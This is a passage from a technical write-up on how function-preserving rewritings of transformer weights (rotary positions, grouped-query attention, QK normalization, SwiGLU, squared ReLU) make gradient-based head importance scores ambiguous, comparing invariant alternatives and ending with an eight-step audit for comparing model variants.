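**Rotary positions** restrict how the query and key weights can be rewritten without changing the model's output, but they don't affect the value and output weights. The model rotates the entries of each query and key in pairs, by an angle that depends on the position. A matrix inserted between query and key cancels only if applying it before or after the rotation gives the same result. Within one pair of entries, only a rotation combined with a uniform scale has this property. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that these are the only query–key rewritings left. A head with 128 dimensions therefore has 64 free scales and 64 free angles, instead of the 16,384 free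 numbers it has without rotary positions. Kim's checklist mentions only one scale per head, which understates the remaining freedom, though that one scale is enough for the ranking theorem.

In **grouped-query attention**, several query heads share one key head and one value head. TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, has 32 query heads and four shared key–value heads. Dividing a shared key matrix by 3 requires multiplying all eight of its query matrices by 3 to keep the attention scores the same. Rescaling can therefore put the four groups in any order, but it can't change how the query heads within a group rank by $W_Q$ gradient, because those gradients all change by the same factor. A raw ranking is thus somewhat better defined in this design than in one where every head has its own keys.

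**Query-key normalization**, which the chain introduces together with rotary positions, removes the length of each query and key before comparing them. The scales of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are then independent. Doubling $W_Q$ leaves the model's output unchanged, except for a tiny effect from the constant that the normalization adds to avoid dividing by zero. The gradient of $W_Q$ halves, and that of $W_K$ stays the same. In a long run, weight decay and the learning rate largely set the two scales, through the mechanism Defazio described for any matrix that feeds a normalization. A difference in weight decay alone could therefore give two variants different query gradients.

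**Value mixing** ties scales together across layers. ValueMix blends a head's values with those of the same head in the previous layer, so doubling $W_V$ in one layer would double only part of the blend. Doubling all of it also requires doubling the previous layer's values, which contain values from the layer before. If the mixing weights stay fixed, each head needs the same scale in all 12 layers, which leaves six free scales instead of 72. Changing the mixing weights as well would allow one more scale per layer, shared by all heads in that layer. Either way, the six heads in the last block can still have different scales, so rescaling can still change the $W_O$ spectrum.

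The possible rescalings of an MLP depend on its activation function. **SwiGLU**, common in recent language models, multiplies an "up" branch by a gate branch that passes through a nonlinear function. Multiplying a hidden value's up weights by $c$ and dividing its output weights by $c$ therefore leaves the layer's output unchanged. Kim rescaled the 5,632 hidden values in each of three TinyLlama layers and compared the 128 with the largest gradients before and after. The median overlap was 0.35, far above the 0.02 expected by chance, but about two thirds of the selected values still changed.

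The chain's MLPs use a squared ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and squares the rest. Multiplying its input by a positive $c$ multiplies its output by $c^2$, so multiplying the input weights by $c$ and dividing the output weights by $c^2$ leaves the MLP's output unchanged. This rescaling multiplies the gradients of the output weights by $c^2$, so the MLP output matrix is no safer as a probe than $W_O$. GELU does not allow the same rescaling, because doubling its input does not multiply its output by a fixed number. In a comparison between a GELU variant and a squared-ReLU variant, only the squared-ReLU variant would have this ambiguity.

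### Scores that stay the same

**Balancing** chooses one standard way to write each pair before measuring. For values and outputs, the scale

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\lVert W_O \rVert_F}{\lVert W_V \rVert_F}}$$

gives both matrices the same norm. Any rescaled version of the head leads to the same balanced pair, so the gradients also agree. In all of Kim's 66 layer tests, and in the 14 tests across whole models, balancing made the two versions select the same heads. It fails for queries and keys that the model normalizes. Suppose both matrices have norm 2 and gradient norm 3. Doubling $W_Q$ alone does not change the function, but after balancing, both gradient norms are 2.12. In such a design a researcher should instead set each matrix to a fixed norm separately.

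**Norm times gradient** multiplies the norm of a matrix by the norm of its gradient. In the two-weight example from the start, the score is 3 for both weights and stays 3 after halving the first weight and doubling the second. It needs no balancing step and works with query-key normalization. Like balancing, it can change if a matrix $T$ stretches some of the head's internal directions more than others. A related pruning score multiplies each individual weight by its gradient and adds the absolute values. Rescaling doesn't change that score either, but a rotation inside the head can.

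**Gradient times activation**, the score used by Michel and colleagues, is more robust when measured on the head's output. Rewriting the weights with an invertible matrix $T$ changes the values a head gathers from $z$ to $zT$ and their gradient from $\partial L/\partial z$ to $(\partial L/\partial z)\,T^{-\top}$, so the inner product of the two stays the same. The head's contribution to the residual stream doesn't change either, nor does the derivative of the loss with respect to a mask variable that multiplies that contribution.

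Kim also derives a gradient norm for the product of two matrices. For values and outputs, it measures how quickly the loss changes as $W_V W_O$ changes, counting only changes that keep the rank of the product. Let $D_V$ and $D_O$ be the two weight gradients, and let $P = W_V^{\top}W_V$, $Q = W_O W_O^{\top}$ and $\Psi = D_O W_O^{\top}$. Then

$$I^2 = \operatorname{tr}(P^{-1} D_O D_O^{\top}) + \operatorname{tr}(Q^{-1} D_V^{\top} D_V) - \operatorname{tr}(Q^{-1} \Psi^{\top} P^{-1} \Psi)$$

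In the two-weight example, each of the three terms is 16, so $I^2 = 16 + 16 - 16$ and $I = 4$. This equals the derivative of the loss with respect to the product of the weights, and it is the same for both ways of writing them. The formula requires full-rank matrices and gives one score for the whole head rather than one for each dimension.

Gradients at the residual stream do not depend on how a head or MLP is written internally. The stream can be rotated, but only if the same rotation applies to the token vectors, every layer and the output matrix, as *ARO* (2026) points out. Rotations preserve the lengths and angles of gradients. A Pre-LN model with separate input and output matrices can also be rescaled, though Kim leaves this rewriting out of the audits because it is only nearly exact. Doubling the token vectors, any position vectors and every matrix that writes to the stream makes the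 stream twice as long, and the normalizations remove the factor again. The gradient then halves at every depth. The shape of a depth profile of stream gradients is therefore meaningful, but its overall level is not. For raw weight gradients, even the shape may not be meaningful, since each layer's matrices can have their own scales.

**Ablation** removes a head's output, which is the same vector in both versions, so the damage is the same too.

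| Score | Unchanged by scaling one matrix up and its partner down | Unchanged by any invertible matrix inside a head | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient norm | No | No | One backward pass |
| Gradient norm after balancing | Yes | No | One backward pass |
| Norm times gradient | Yes | No | One backward pass |
| Gradient times activation at the head's output | Yes | Yes | One backward pass |
| Gradient norm of the product | Yes | Yes | One backward pass and small matrix inversions |
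| Gradient at the residual stream | Yes | Yes | One backward pass, but no score for single heads |
| Ablation | Yes | Yes | One forward pass per component |

### Why an invariant score can still be useless

A head's parameter count stays the same under all of these rewritings, but it does not show which heads matter. Invariance removes one source of error without connecting the score to the model's behaviour. Balancing the ELECTRA model makes both versions lose the same 22 heads, but Kim warns that the shared choice can still be a bad one. Likewise, norm times gradient gave the same top three heads before and after rewriting in all 66 tests, but these may not be the three heads whose removal does the most damage.

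The gap between gradients and ablation remains for every gradient score in the table. For example, redundant heads with zero gradients also have zero gradients in every other version of the model that computes the same function.

A raw gradient can also be the right measurement for questions about training, because the way the weights are written affects what the optimizer does next. Kim compared a single AdamW step in one RoBERTa layer before and after rewriting the value–output pairs. The step changed the products of the matrices 3.5 times as much in the rewritten model, and in a noticeably different direction (cosine 0.68). A raw $W_O$ spectrum can therefore describe how a particular run is updating $W_O$, but it cannot by itself support a claim about what the trained function depends on.

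### Running the audit on two variants

Kim's procedure tests one model at a time. For a comparison between variants, it becomes:

1. **List the exact rewritings of each design.** Check on paper that they preserve the function, including any biases. If a component has none, record that, because its score then has no ambiguity of this kind.
2. **Measure the natural imbalance.** Compute the balancing scale of every pair in both variants. For matrices that feed a normalization, compare their norms instead. This needs only the weights.
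3. **Choose the scales.** Use the measured range first, then 0.5 to 2, 0.25 to 4 and 0.125 to 10. Give the heads different scales, since a common scale would miss the effect on rankings and spectra.
4. **Rewrite each model and check its outputs.** Turn off reduced-precision arithmetic and record the largest difference in logits and the share of changed predictions. If predictions change by more than rounding can explain, the rewriting is wrong and the run has to be discarded. The only changed predictions in Kim's audits came from rounding in one GPT-2 Large layer, at a rate of 0.05%.
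5. **Recompute the scores on the same text.** Report the rank correlation, the overlap among as many top components as the study actually uses, and the ratio of the average scores. For a spectrum, report the effective rank and slope.
6. **Test the comparison itself.** Rewrite the two variants independently and see whether the conclusion changes. If variant A has an effective rank of 60 and variant B of 50, but rewriting B within its measured range moves it between 47 and 53, the difference survives. If B moves between 40 and 62, it doesn't.
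7. **Repeat with an invariant score.** Use ablation when the claim is about which components matter, or norm times gradient when ablation would take too much compute.
8. **Decide how to report the result.** A conclusion that changes within the measured range needs balanced weights or a different score. One that changes only under stronger scales can stand if the researcher states how the weights were written when the gradients were computed.
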